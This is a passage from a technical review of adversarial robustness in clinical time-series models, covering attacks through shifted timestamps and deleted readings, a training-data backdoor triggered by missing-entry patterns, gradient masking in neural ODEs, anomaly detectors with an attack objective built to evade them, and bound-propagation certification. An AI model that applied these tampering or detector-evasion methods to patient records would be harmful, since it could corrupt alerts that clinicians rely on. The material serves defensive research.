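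Agniel and colleagues then predicted survival from each test's result alone and from its timing alone, meaning the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. Timing is informative because doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour.

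These figures probably overstate the value of timing in intensive care. The cohort includes outpatients, so the hour of a test partly separates inpatients from outpatients, although Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only some of the effect. For lactate, among other tests, the result also predicted better than the timing, though the two together did best. Still, some of the signal remains within intensive care. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of MIMIC-III in which the pattern of missing entries alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.68.

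### How a gap changes the input to GRU-D

GRU-D, the recurrent network that blends a variable's last reading with its training average, turns elapsed time directly into a number. If δ is the time since the last reading, the weight on that reading is

$$\gamma = \exp\big(-\max(0,\, w\delta + b)\big),$$

and the network receives

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\, x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{x}.$$

Training sets w and b for each variable. Suppose that for lactate, w is 0.1 per hour, b is 0 and the average x̄ is 2.0 mmol/L. If a patient's last reading was 4.0 mmol/L, then after 2 hours γ is 0.82 and the network receives about 3.64. After 10 hours γ is 0.37 and it receives about 2.74, though no recorded value has changed.

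An attacker who altered the timestamp to make a two-hour-old sample seem ten hours old would cause the same drop of 0.90 mmol/L. With the standard deviation of 2 mmol/L assumed earlier, that is 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the ε = 0.1 allowed for direct edits. Just after a reading of 4.0, each hour of delay lowers the input by nearly 0.2 mmol/L, which is almost the whole allowance. If the last reading had been 2.0, no delay would have changed this input. Shifting a timestamp therefore changes the input most when the last reading was far from average, and such readings are often the clinically important ones.

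Deleting a reading can have a larger effect. With the same settings, GRU-D receives 3.45 for the invented patient's lactate at 5:00, based on the 3.5 measured 20 minutes earlier. If an attacker deletes that measurement, GRU-D receives 2.0 instead, based on the reading of 2.0 at 1:20. The deletion also changes the mask and the elapsed times, which GRU-D also uses.

### How a shifted time changes an ODE-RNN

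In the ODE-RNN, the gap between two readings sets how long the solver runs before the next update. If an attacker changes the time of the invented patient's first blood sample from 1:20 to 1:50, the solver runs for 50 minutes before that update and 10 after it, instead of 20 and 40. The solver still covers one hour in total, but the hidden state has less time to evolve after the update.

A one-dimensional toy version shows the size of such an effect. Let the state decay as dh/dt = −0.5h per hour, let it equal 1 at 1:00, and let the blood sample add 1. Just before the 2:00 heart rate arrives, the state is

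$$e^{-0.5} + e^{-0.5 \times 40/60} \approx 1.32.$$

With the sample at 1:50, the second exponent covers only 10 minutes and the state is 1.53, compared with 0.61 when the sample is deleted. A trained encoder has many dimensions and a more complicated update, so a shift could move the prediction in either direction.

The network's result can change abruptly when a shifted timestamp reverses the order of two readings. If a blood sample recorded just before a 2:00 heart rate reading is moved to 2:01, the network processes the heart rate first. Each update depends on the current state, so swapping the two updates generally gives a different result, even if the timestamp moved by only a minute or two.

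Models that use a grid respond differently again. The table applies three edits to the invented record, with the lactate settings above.

| Edit | Hourly grid, forward imputation | GRU-D | ODE-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the 4:40 lactate to 4:10 | No change, because the row is the same | Lactate input at 5:00 falls from 3.45 to 3.38 | Update comes 10 minutes after the 4:00 reading, not 40 |
| Delete the 4:40 lactate | Lactate falls from 3.5 to 2.0 in the last two rows | Lactate input at 5:00 falls from 3.45 to 2.00 | State evolves from 4:00 to 5:00 with no update |
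| Add a lactate of 2.0 at 3:00 | Only the mask changes | Only the mask and elapsed times change | The 3:00 update receives a lactate value as well |

### Imputation and sepsis alerts

Siddappa and colleagues measured how much the choice of imputation method alone changes which patients receive an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data cover 40,336 intensive-care patients from two US hospital systems, with 71.9% of entries missing. They filled the gaps in nine ways and trained the same type of decision-tree classifier on each version. Each classifier then flagged the 10% of the 12,101 test patients with the highest predicted risk, or 1,211 people.

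The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of patients on both by the number on at least one. Eight of the nine methods fill gaps with averages or reconstructed values. In 22 of the 28 pairs among these eight, the AUCs did not differ significantly, yet the lists overlapped by only 0.518 to 0.750. At 0.518, two lists share about 826 of their 1,211 patients, so a hospital that switched methods would replace about 385 flagged patients with no significant change in AUC. Forward imputation had the highest AUC (0.816) but agreed least with the other methods, with overlaps of 0.40 to 0.45, which means about four in ten flagged patients would differ.

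Most of the patients who moved on or off a list did not have sepsis, so switching methods mainly exchanges one set of false alarms for another. But it also changes which patients with sepsis are flagged. Of 880 such patients in the test set, forward imputation and a neural-network method both flagged 249, forward imputation alone flagged 111, and the neural-network method alone flagged 74.

Some of this disagreement may come from ordinary variation in training, since Siddappa and colleagues used only one random seed. The two most similar methods share a network design and differ mainly in how they use random noise, yet they overlapped by only 0.750. Siddappa and colleagues also withheld the mask and elapsed times from the classifier, which makes it more dependent on the filled values than many clinical models are. They ran GRU-D one hour at a time, so they did not test it on a patient's whole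 history, as it is usually used.

This experiment shows that predictions for patients close to the alert threshold are sensitive to imputed values, even without an attacker. An attacker who deletes a reading gains some control over those values, and gains more under forward imputation than under mean imputation, because forward imputation can copy one reading into many later cells.

### Why these changes do not fit a ball around the values

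An ℓ∞ certificate covers small changes to the values in a record, but it does not cover the deletion of a single lactate measurement, even if that deletion is harmless.

Adding the mask to the ball does not help, because each mask entry is either 0 or 1. A limit below 1 forbids every flip, and a limit of 1 allows all of them at once, which for the invented record's 24 cells would mean nearly 17 million possible masks, including an empty one. Measuring a deletion by its effect on the filled-in values also fails, because the same deletion then has a different size under each imputation method. Adding a lactate of 2.0 at 3:00 would even have size zero on the grid, although the mask would then indicate that someone ordered a test.

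A cap on the number of edits suits deletions better. With at most two deletions, the invented record of nine readings has 46 possible versions, counting the original, and a record of 300 readings has 45,151. A computer can run the model on every version and determine whether the prediction ever changes, without computing bounds. With up to five deletions, the 300-reading record has about 20 billion versions, too many to check in practice, though certificates based on random deletion can avoid the enumeration. Even single insertions are harder to list, because the attacker also chooses a value and a time. If the values may also vary within ε, each version needs its own proof.

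Timestamps are continuous, so it is easy to specify a limit on how far each reading can move, such as five minutes. This works as long as no reading can overtake another. The closest neighbours in the invented record are 20 minutes apart, so any limit below 10 minutes preserves the order. With a larger limit, a verifier also has to cover the possible reorderings. In a busy record, neighbours may be only a minute apart, so even a five-minute limit could change their order.

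Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, met the same difficulty in models that predict the time and type of the next event in a sequence. They compare two sequences position by position, after measuring all times from the first event:

$$\sum_i \Big[\, \big|(t_i' - t_1') - (t_i - t_1)\big| + \rho\,\mathbb{I}[c_i' \neq c_i] \,\Big].$$

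Here t is an event's time, c is its type, and ρ is the penalty for each position whose type changes. If each row of the invented record counts as one event, moving the 1:20 blood sample to 1:55 gives a distance of 35 minutes. Moving it to 2:05 gives 45 minutes plus 2ρ, because the sample and the 2:00 heart rate swap positions. Moving every row by twelve hours gives a distance of zero.

That last property suits a model that uses only the gaps between events, but it would be a bad fit for one that receives the time of day as input, given what Agniel and colleagues found about tests at 4 am. A distance for clinical records has to match the information the model receives.

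### Attacks at prediction time

No published attack seems to search for the most damaging changes to the timestamps or mask entries of clinical measurements at prediction time. SurvAttack, which targets predictions of acute kidney injury, comes close by adding and removing medical codes, but these codes have no measured values and leave no missing values for a model to fill in.

Attacks on event times exist for other kinds of data. Chakraborty and colleagues first choose a new order for the events, then add noise to the times, penalizing noise that disturbs that order. Searching all possible orders is infeasible for long sequences, so they train a network to produce a differentiable approximation of a reordering. They report a large loss of accuracy on four real data sets, even for models trained on altered sequences. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (2021) applies PGD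 to the times at which a sensor's pixels record events, and also adds false events. Larger time shifts sometimes weakened this attack, because an event moved into a neighbouring time bin could still give the network the same information.

Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap in clinical research. The state of an ODE-RNN changes smoothly with each measurement time as long as the order of readings stays fixed, so PGD could follow the gradient as it does for values. A tester could find the most harmful single deletion by trying each reading in turn. The GRU-D and ODE-RNN calculations show only that such attacks are possible, and the size of the danger will remain unknown until someone runs these attacks on patient records.

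Random changes to records give a little indirect evidence about these attacks. *CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and time-series models on multiple-choice questions about intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, then disturbed the records without searching for the worst case. For one family, Qwen3.6, removing the timestamps lowered accuracy by 3.2%, and jittering the times of observations irrelevant to the question lowered it by 2.0%. Another group of models changed its answer in 54.6% of cases when irrelevant entries were removed. But many of the tested models, including these, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that is guessing can change its answer for almost any reason, so these results are weak evidence about models that predict well.

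### A backdoor in the pattern of missing entries

The clearest attack on clinical time series through missing data is a backdoor attack, in which someone plants altered records in the training data so that the trained model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a pattern of missing entries as the trigger.

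The experiments used MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from 17 variables over the first 48 hours of intensive care. The models tested were a linear model, a simple feed-forward network, an LSTM and a GRU, each given the missingness mask along with the filled-in values. The altered training records carried the trigger pattern and the wrong outcome. Depending on the outcome the attacker chose, the trigger could make a survivor look likely to die or a dying patient look likely to survive.

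Altering 0.4% of the training records made the linear model give the attacker's prediction for 98% of records with the trigger. An earlier backdoor that changed recorded values needed 3%. With 2% of the training records altered, the area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy measure suited to rare outcomes, fell by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger. All four models did worse on these records than random guessing, which scores 0.115 on this test set. On unaltered records, this measure fell by only about 0.01 on average, so a hospital that checked the model's ordinary accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

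The attacker needs considerable access, including some control over the training data and, later, the ability to impose the pattern on a patient's record. The trigger replaces the record's whole pattern of missing entries, a much larger change than deleting a reading or two. A neural network generated the trigger patterns from real ones, and Joe and colleagues judge them hard to detect because they are numerically similar to genuine masks. They did not ask anyone to look for the altered records. They acknowledge that the attack is difficult against a model that does not receive the mask, but dropping the mask would remove a source of accuracy.

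An attacker can also use missing entries without planting a trigger. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2024), the attacker starts with a complete data set and chooses which entries to hide, based on how the analyst is expected to handle the gaps. The remaining values are all genuine, so checking them against their source would not reveal the attack.

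A model with a backdoor of this kind could still have a robustness certificate. If the proof covers only small changes to values and holds the mask fixed, it may correctly certify a record without the trigger but does not cover the same record once the trigger is added.

### Merging measurements that are close in time

If small differences in timing should not matter, a developer can try to train a model to disregard them. *Temporal-Clustering Invariance in Irregular Healthcare Time Series* (Bahadori and Lipton, 2019) starts from the idea that it should make little difference whether a patient has several blood tests at once or in quick succession. During training, its method randomly merges neighbouring rows, averages their times and values, and records how many rows each merged row combines. In one version, rows closer together are more likely to merge. The invented patient's rows at 1:00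 and 1:20 could become a single row at 1:10 with a count of 2.

The count is included because how often a patient is measured can itself indicate severe illness, as Agniel and colleagues also suggest. Merging two samples taken minutes apart probably loses little information, but merging samples from different days could hide that a doctor repeated the test early.

Bahadori and Lipton also built a model that combines predictions from several coarser versions of the same record, which improved accuracy modestly. On MIMIC-III mortality it reached an average precision of 53.92%, compared with 51.53% for a published LSTM. Much of that gain came from better data preparation, since a plain GRU on the same prepared data reached 52.63%. Training that GRU on merged records as well lowered its score slightly, to 52.40%. Merging did help a deliberately oversized convolutional network, which otherwise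 overfitted quickly.

The robustness test also used that convolutional network. Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, which here changed only the values, the version trained with merged records kept a higher AUC than the version trained without them. Bahadori and Lipton attribute the improvement to the averaging, which alters values as well as times, and state that they did not intend the experiment as evidence of robustness to attack. They suggest that adversarial training, or training on attacked records, might help a network that receives the times as an input learn to tolerate jitter, but they did not test this.

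## Defences without guarantees and why neural ODEs looked robust

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacked records. This is adversarial training, and researchers write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here x_i is a patient's record, y_i is the true outcome, and 𝓛 is the error of the model f with parameters θ. The attacker looks for the allowed change δ_i that raises this error most (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for the θ that keeps the resulting error low (the outer minimum).

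For the invented patient with ε = 0.1, PGD might raise every heart rate by 2 beats per minute and lower each lactate by 0.2 mmol/L. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to reduce the error on that altered record. This changes the model's weak points, so PGD has to search again the next time the patient's record is used. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses ten PGD steps per update, which makes training take about eleven times as much computation. Training this way usually lowers accuracy too, by more than 10% in the work on images that the paper describes.

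PGD finds a record that the model handles badly, but not necessarily the worst one, so a low training error does not prove that the model handles the worst case well. The model also trains only against changes that the inner search can make, so training on shifts of 0.1 standard deviations does not prepare it for the deletion of a lactate result. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* measures distance in the inner problem after aligning the two series in time, so a peak that arrives slightly later counts as a small change. This method did better than earlier adversarial training in the paper's experiments, but an alignment distance still compares values, and a missing entry has no value to compare.

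### Continuous-time models lose their lead

In *Adversarial Training in Continuous-Time Models and Irregularly Sampled Time-Series*, Li, Lechner and colleagues (2023) studied how adversarial training affects models built for irregularly sampled data. This Li is not the lead author of MIRA. In a summary of the student project behind the paper, Li describes forecasting tests of a discrete model (an LSTM) and a continuous one (a liquid time-constant network) on evenly and unevenly sampled series, with and without attacks.

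An LSTM performs one update per row, whether the previous row was 20 minutes or ten hours ago. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies in Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (2020) gives this as a reason to use continuous-time models on irregular data. In *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020), the state follows a differential equation whose speed depends on the input. A unit's time constant, roughly how long it takes to forget, is τ/(1 + τf), where f is the output of a small network. If τ is 2 hours, the time constant is 2 hours when f is 0 and half an hour when f is 1.5.

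Li and colleagues found that continuous-time models tended to do better than discrete ones with ordinary training, especially on irregular series. With adversarial training, the advantage almost disappeared. A second version of the abstract, subtitled *A First Look*, repeats the main result but omits the remark about irregular series, so that finding may be less certain.

They suggest that adversarial training interferes with how these models represent time. A more ordinary explanation also fits, which is that training on worst-case records lowers every model's accuracy, and the models that were most accurate to begin with have further to fall. Distinguishing the two would require a test that varied only the timing. Li's summary is more positive, reporting that training with altered data, weights and timing improved the liquid network's performance. These findings can both be true, because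 a liquid network can perform better than it did before and still lose its lead over an LSTM.

### The case for inherent robustness

An older claim is that neural ODEs resist attacks even with ordinary training. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) still start from it in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*. One argument for it is that, under mild conditions, two solutions of the same differential equation never cross. A one-dimensional state that starts at 0.4 must therefore end between the states that started at 0.3 and 0.5. If the output layer has a single threshold and both of those states lead to the right prediction, every state that starts between them does too.

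This argument is sound in one dimension but weakens quickly in higher dimensions. In a 20-dimensional state space, paths can go around each other, so neighbouring paths no longer confine a state. Even in one dimension, the gap between paths can grow without any paths crossing. Under dh/dt = 2h, every gap grows by a factor of e⁶, about 400, in three hours.

*Liquid Time-constant Networks* proves that the state and the time constant stay within a finite range. This bound prevents them from growing without limit, but it does not stop a small change to the input from moving the state from one end of the range to the other.

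Lyapunov stability, a notion from control theory, addresses the gap itself. A system is stable in this sense if, for any tolerance, there is a starting distance small enough that two paths starting within it stay within the tolerance for all later time. Huang and colleagues designed a network called SONet to have this property. Each block has two coupled states:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{\top} z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(W x - \gamma z).$$

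The same weight matrix W appears in both equations, with opposite signs. Without the nonlinearity σ and the small damping γ, the pair (x, z) only rotates. Rotation preserves distance, so two inputs that start 0.1 apart stay 0.1 apart.

The theorem states that a safe starting distance exists but does not give its value, so it cannot certify any particular input. It also assumes positive damping, but the experiments set the damping coefficient γ to 0. Finally, the proof ends with a bound on the norm of a single state, which for a nonlinear system does not bound the distance between two states.

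Still, in the first tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, SONet correctly classified 61.62% of test images under a 20-step PGD attack, without any adversarial training. A conventional network trained with TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training, classified 45.24% correctly and was also less accurate on clean images. A hybrid called SOBlock, which uses the stable block only in its first layer, was slightly more accurate than SONet on both attacked and clean images.

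### Gradients that mislead the attack

Huang and colleagues then found that the robustness depended on the numerical solver. SOBlock with DOPRI5, a widely used adaptive solver, kept 71.20% accuracy under 20-step PGD in a larger base network. Its accuracy was 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. An ordinary neural ODE, without the stable design, also kept some accuracy with DOPRI5 (42.69%) but none with fixed steps. Changing the solver should not have removed all the protection if the equation itself provided it.

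An adaptive solver can hide a weakness from PGD in the following way. DOPRI5 takes a trial step of size h and calculates two estimates of the new state, one more accurate than the other. It divides their difference by the tolerance to get an error score. If the score exceeds 1, it rejects the step and tries a smaller one. Leaving aside limits on how fast steps may change, the new size is

$$h_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,h \cdot \left(\frac{1}{\text{err}}\right)^{1/5},$$

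where 0.9 is one common choice of safety factor. A score of 32 cuts the step to 45% of its size.

The score depends on the state, so changing the input changes the steps. In one attack by Huang and colleagues, a middle step boundary moved from 0.423 to 0.409 on a time axis from 0 to 1, and another appeared at 0.981. Each new arrangement of steps has its own small numerical error, which carries into the gradient.

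Suppose raising a heart rate truly increases the model's error by 0.02 per standard deviation, but the solver adds a local slope of −0.05. The computed gradient is then −0.03. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it lowers the heart rate by a full step when it should raise it. When this happens across many readings, the attack keeps producing harmless records, and the tester counts the model as robust. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking.

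To check for it, Huang and colleagues ran longer attacks and two other kinds of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses gradients, but works on the margin between logits, which remains informative when the ordinary training error is nearly flat. SPSA uses no gradient. It changes every input value at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and uses many of these pairs to estimate which way to move. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

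| Model | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SPSA estimates gradients, so it should do worse than an attack that computes them, and the SPSA column shows that it does against the TRADES network. It does far better against SONet and SOBlock, which makes sense only if the computed gradients are bad. SOBlock also shows that running a longer attack is not enough of a check, since it withstood 1,000 steps of PGD on most images but failed on every image under Carlini–Wagner.

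It is less clear how much the solver contributed. The Carlini–Wagner attack computes its gradients through the same solver and succeeds, so the solver does not destroy them. Tightening DOPRI5's tolerance a hundredfold, which should remove most of the numerical error, lowered SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 71.20% to 63.87%. The comparison with fixed steps is confounded because one large step can break the stability of the underlying equation. In the simplest rotating system, a single Euler step of size 1 stretches every distance by 41%. However, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step changes distances by less than 1%, and the network that used one also scored 0%. The title's "might be" seems about right for the mechanism, but the PGD results certainly overstated the robustness by a wide margin.

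These tests used only photographs, but latent ODEs for patient records often use adaptive solvers too, so their PGD scores deserve the same suspicion. A tester can also check the attack itself by removing the limit on perturbation size. The attacker can then replace the whole record with another patient's, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Controlled solvers restrict the choice of step sizes so that a verifier can follow them. They narrow the problem but do not by themselves make a model robust.

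### Training for stability since 2020

Some work on stable neural ODEs now addresses the harm that stability can do. A model that drew every patient's state to the same equilibrium would be perfectly stable but would predict the same thing for everyone. Luo and colleagues object that earlier methods that force all states towards one equilibrium leave the classes close together. They consider other methods, which give each training example its own equilibrium, too rigid in a different way.

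Their alternative, Zubov-Net, gives each class an equilibrium and tries to match the class's decision region to the region of attraction, the set of starting states that eventually flow to it. For each class the network learns a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and converts it to W = 1 − e^(−V). A theorem by Zubov says that the region of attraction is exactly the set where W is below 1, provided W obeys a particular equation along every path:

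$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\Phi\,(1 - W),$$

where Φ is positive away from the equilibrium. Training penalises violations of this equation at sampled points. Two further penalties push each example into its own class's region and keep the regions apart.

On four image datasets, Luo and colleagues report high accuracy and better resistance to noise and to white-box and black-box attacks. They also prove a certified margin for a network that minimises all three penalties. Training only gets near a minimum and evaluates the equation at finitely many points, so the proof does not automatically cover the trained network. A region of attraction also describes where a state goes as time tends to infinity, whereas a classifier stops at a fixed time. None of the four datasets contains irregular time series or patient data.

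Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, measure growth over the time the network actually runs. If Φ(t, x₀) is the state at time t for a path that starts at x₀, the largest finite-time exponent is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln \lVert D_{x_0}\Phi(t, x_0)\rVert_2 .$$

The norm is the largest factor by which a tiny change in x₀ can grow. An exponent of 0.5 per hour over six hours means a factor of e³, so a gap of 0.1 becomes about 2. An exponent of 0 means the gap stays the same size in the worst direction.

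In a trained classifier, the largest exponents form a ridge along the class boundary, where nearly identical inputs have to end up far apart. Kuehn and Wöhrer add a penalty for exponents far from zero, applied only early in the run to save computation. The penalty flattened the ridge and made the network less sensitive to its input. They demonstrate the method on two-dimensional toy data, which again is neither irregularly sampled nor clinical.

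The decoder's exponent is not enough to establish that a latent ODE is robust. It describes the effect of changes to the starting state z₀, but an attacker changes the readings, which reach z₀ through an encoder whose state jumps at every measurement. If the encoder is sensitive to those changes, the model is still easy to attack even when the decoder is not sensitive to changes in z₀. The exponent also describes only infinitesimal changes around one input, and a record 0.1 standard deviations away may have quite a different exponent.

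### Detecting altered records

A detector looks for tampered records without changing the model. In *RADAR* (2020), Wang, Tang and colleagues built one for the setting of the 2018 sparse attack. They used that study's prepared MIMIC-III data and trained an LSTM that predicted death with an AUC of 0.812.

RADAR is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. It reads the whole record forwards and backwards and reconstructs all 48 hourly rows. Because it was trained only on unaltered records, its reconstruction of an unusual record tends to be closer to the training data than the record itself. RADAR then calculates three scores: the distance between the record and its reconstruction, the difference between the mortality model's predictions for the two, and the entropy of the model's prediction for the reconstruction, which measures uncertainty. A prediction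 of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20, and one of 55% to 45% has 0.69, close to the maximum. RADAR flags the record if any score exceeds its threshold.

Wang and colleagues report that RADAR detected more than 90% of attacked records with thresholds that let 95% of clean records pass. Larger changes were easier to detect. Uncertainty contributed most to detection, so RADAR works mainly because undoing an attack leaves the mortality model's prediction uncertain, and less because the record looks unusual.

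In a hospital, the 5% of false alarms would matter more than the missed attacks. If someone tampered with one record in 1,000, staff would check about 50 clean records to find it. If the 95% applies to each score separately, the three scores could together flag up to 15% of clean records.

The data may also have made detection easier. As in the 2018 attack, each missing value was filled in with the patient's average for that variable, so a sparse edit to a filled-in value leaves a spike in a flat line. A hospital could catch such edits without a neural network by recalculating the averages.

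Wang and colleagues also use RADAR to correct predictions. Because there are only two outcomes, they reverse the prediction for any record it flags. Accuracy under attack then rose above accuracy on clean records, because RADAR undid the reversals the attack had caused. The rule would be dangerous in use, because an attacker who knew of it could cause a wrong prediction without fooling the mortality model, by making RADAR flag a correctly classified record.

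### When the attacker knows of the detector

Wang and colleagues tried a stealthier attack by adding a term meant to make altered records follow the same distribution as clean ones, and it lowered the detection rate. However, the term is a normal density with fixed, equal spread in every direction, so it depends only on the squared distance between the altered record and the original. It therefore favours small changes rather than realistic ones. This is consistent with their measurements for the sparse version of the attack, where the average total change fell from 0.815 to 0.524 while the measured difference between the attacked and clean distributions rose slightly, from 0.736 to 0.811.

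Razmi, Lou and colleagues, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, came closer to testing an informed attacker. They attacked RETAIN, a recurrent network that shows how much each measurement contributed to its prediction. The attack distorts these contributions without changing the predicted class, so a doctor would see the same prediction with a misleading explanation. One version also keeps the prediction confident, because detectors inspect a model's outputs too. RADAR caught every conventional attack on RETAIN but a much smaller share of these.

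This shows that RADAR has a blind spot, though not how it would fare against an informed attempt to change the prediction. An attack that leaves the class alone has an easier time looking normal. The harder test would put RADAR's own scores into the attacker's objective:

$$\max\{Z_{y}(\tilde X) - Z_{\tilde y}(\tilde X),\, 0\} \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{3} c_j \max\{M_j(\tilde X) - \tau_j,\, 0\}.$$

The first term is zero once the prediction flips. M_j is one of the three scores, τ_j is its threshold, and c_j is the weight on its term. If the sum reaches zero, the altered record has changed the prediction and passed the detector. The autoencoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with its parameters could follow gradients through it as easily as through the mortality model. Neither group ran this attack. Razmi and colleagues also propose cleaning records with an autoencoder before explaining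 them. This restored the explanations better than an established method on 100 samples, but they had built those attacks against RETAIN alone.

Later detectors are designed more for attacks they have not seen. *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) looks for anomalies in a model's explanations and claims to handle different attacks without retraining. Relying on explanations is risky, because Razmi and colleagues were able to manipulate them. *ROAST* (2026) selects which patients to train a detector on, adds attacked examples, and tests whether the selection carries over to other attack algorithms. Its baseline is trained only on clean records but keeps a setting that treats half of them as outliers. This setting will cause many false alarms, so comparisons of precision favour the new method.

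### What these defences leave undecided

A hospital that uses adversarial training, checks for misleading gradients and installs a detector still cannot tell whether some untried record would cause a false alarm, or whether the detector would flag that record. Attacks give only lower bounds on the worst score, and ruling out a false alarm requires an upper bound. A verifier may be unable to provide one for an adversarially trained model; Zeqiri and colleagues certified none of the test inputs for neural ODEs trained this way.

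Wang (2022), the lead author of RADAR, also classes RADAR as an empirical defence in the doctoral thesis *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, then turns to methods with proofs of robustness. Those proofs cover single-variable time series and word substitutions in text. Certifying an intensive-care forecast requires bounds that hold across dozens of variables, through an encoder whose state jumps at each reading and a solver with adaptive step sizes.

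## How output bounds are computed for a latent ODE

To rule out a false alarm, a verifier must account for all the allowed records at once. It does this by bound propagation, which starts with limits on each input and calculates limits on every quantity the network computes from those inputs, up to the output. A latent ODE applies thousands of operations to a record, but an example with one equation and two solver steps is enough to show why the limits widen and how a verifier can keep them narrow.

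### Intervals and linear bounds

The equation dz/dt = −z describes a state that decays towards zero. Suppose the starting value z₀ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiplies the current rate of change by the step size and adds the result to the state. With two steps of 0.5, it computes

$$z_1 = z_0 + 0.5\,(-z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + 0.5\,(-z_1).$$

Interval bound propagation tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and always combines the worst cases. Since z₀ is at least 0.9 and −0.5z₀ is at least −0.55, their sum, z₁, is at least 0.35. Likewise, z₁ is at most 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. The same calculation for the second step bounds z₂ within [0.025, 0.475].

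These ranges are far too wide. Each step halves the state, so the true ranges are [0.45, 0.55] and then [0.225, 0.275]. The lower limit of 0.35 uses z₀ = 0.9 in one term and z₀ = 1.1 in the other, although z₀ must have the same value in both. The interval's width grows by 50% at every step, so after ten steps it would be 11.5, compared with 0.0002 for the true range.

Linear bound propagation expresses each quantity in terms of the ones it was computed from, and inserts numerical ranges only at the end. Since z₂ = 0.5z₁ and z₁ = 0.5z₀, substitution gives z₂ = 0.25z₀, and inserting the range of z₀ then gives the exact range of z₂, [0.225, 0.275]. In a network, the verifier bounds each layer's outputs from below and above by linear expressions in the previous layer's outputs, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the inputs.

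The substitution is exact here because the equation is linear. Networks also contain nonlinear functions, most often the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the limits l and u on the input have the same sign, the ReLU behaves as a straight line and the verifier loses nothing. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

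$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

For an input between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75. At x = 0 it allows a value of 0.75, although the ReLU returns 0. The lower line λx is valid for any λ from 0 to 1. The area between the lines is 2 when λ = 1 and 6 when λ = 0, so λ = 1 is the usual choice. But the smallest area does not always give the best bounds on the final output. According to *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026), the α-CROWN method therefore optimises these slopes for the property it has to prove.

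A verifier can remove the error by splitting the ReLU's input range at zero, since the ReLU is exactly zero on [−1, 0] and exactly x on [0, 3]. But 30 unstable ReLUs can produce over a billion combinations, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the difficulty to neural ODEs. Even with a five-dimensional state, deciding whether a discretised path enters a target region is NP-complete within a given number of steps and undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. The paper concludes that exact verifiers slow down over long integration times because the problem itself is hard. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

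### A solver with a finite choice of steps

Zeqiri and colleagues base their method, GAINS, on linear bounds, accepting that the resulting limits may be too wide. The first obstacle is the adaptive solver in the decoder, which changes its step size from h to h·δ^(−1/p). Here δ is the solver's error score (the gap between its two estimates, divided by the tolerance), and p is the solver's order, which measures how quickly its error falls as the steps get smaller.

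Over a set of records, δ can take a range of values rather than the single value it has for one record. If δ can be anything from 0.5 to 2 and p is 5, the next step can have any length from 0.87h to 1.15h. Each length takes the solver to a different time, where the step length is computed again. There are therefore infinitely many possible sequences of steps, but bound propagation requires a definite list of operations.

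GAINS therefore replaces the adaptive solver with a controlled adaptive solver, which can only multiply its step by a whole number α, keep it, or divide it by α:

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} \alpha h & \text{if } \delta \le \alpha^{-p},\\ h & \text{if } \alpha^{-p} < \delta \le 1,\\ h/\alpha & \text{if } \delta > 1. \end{cases}$$

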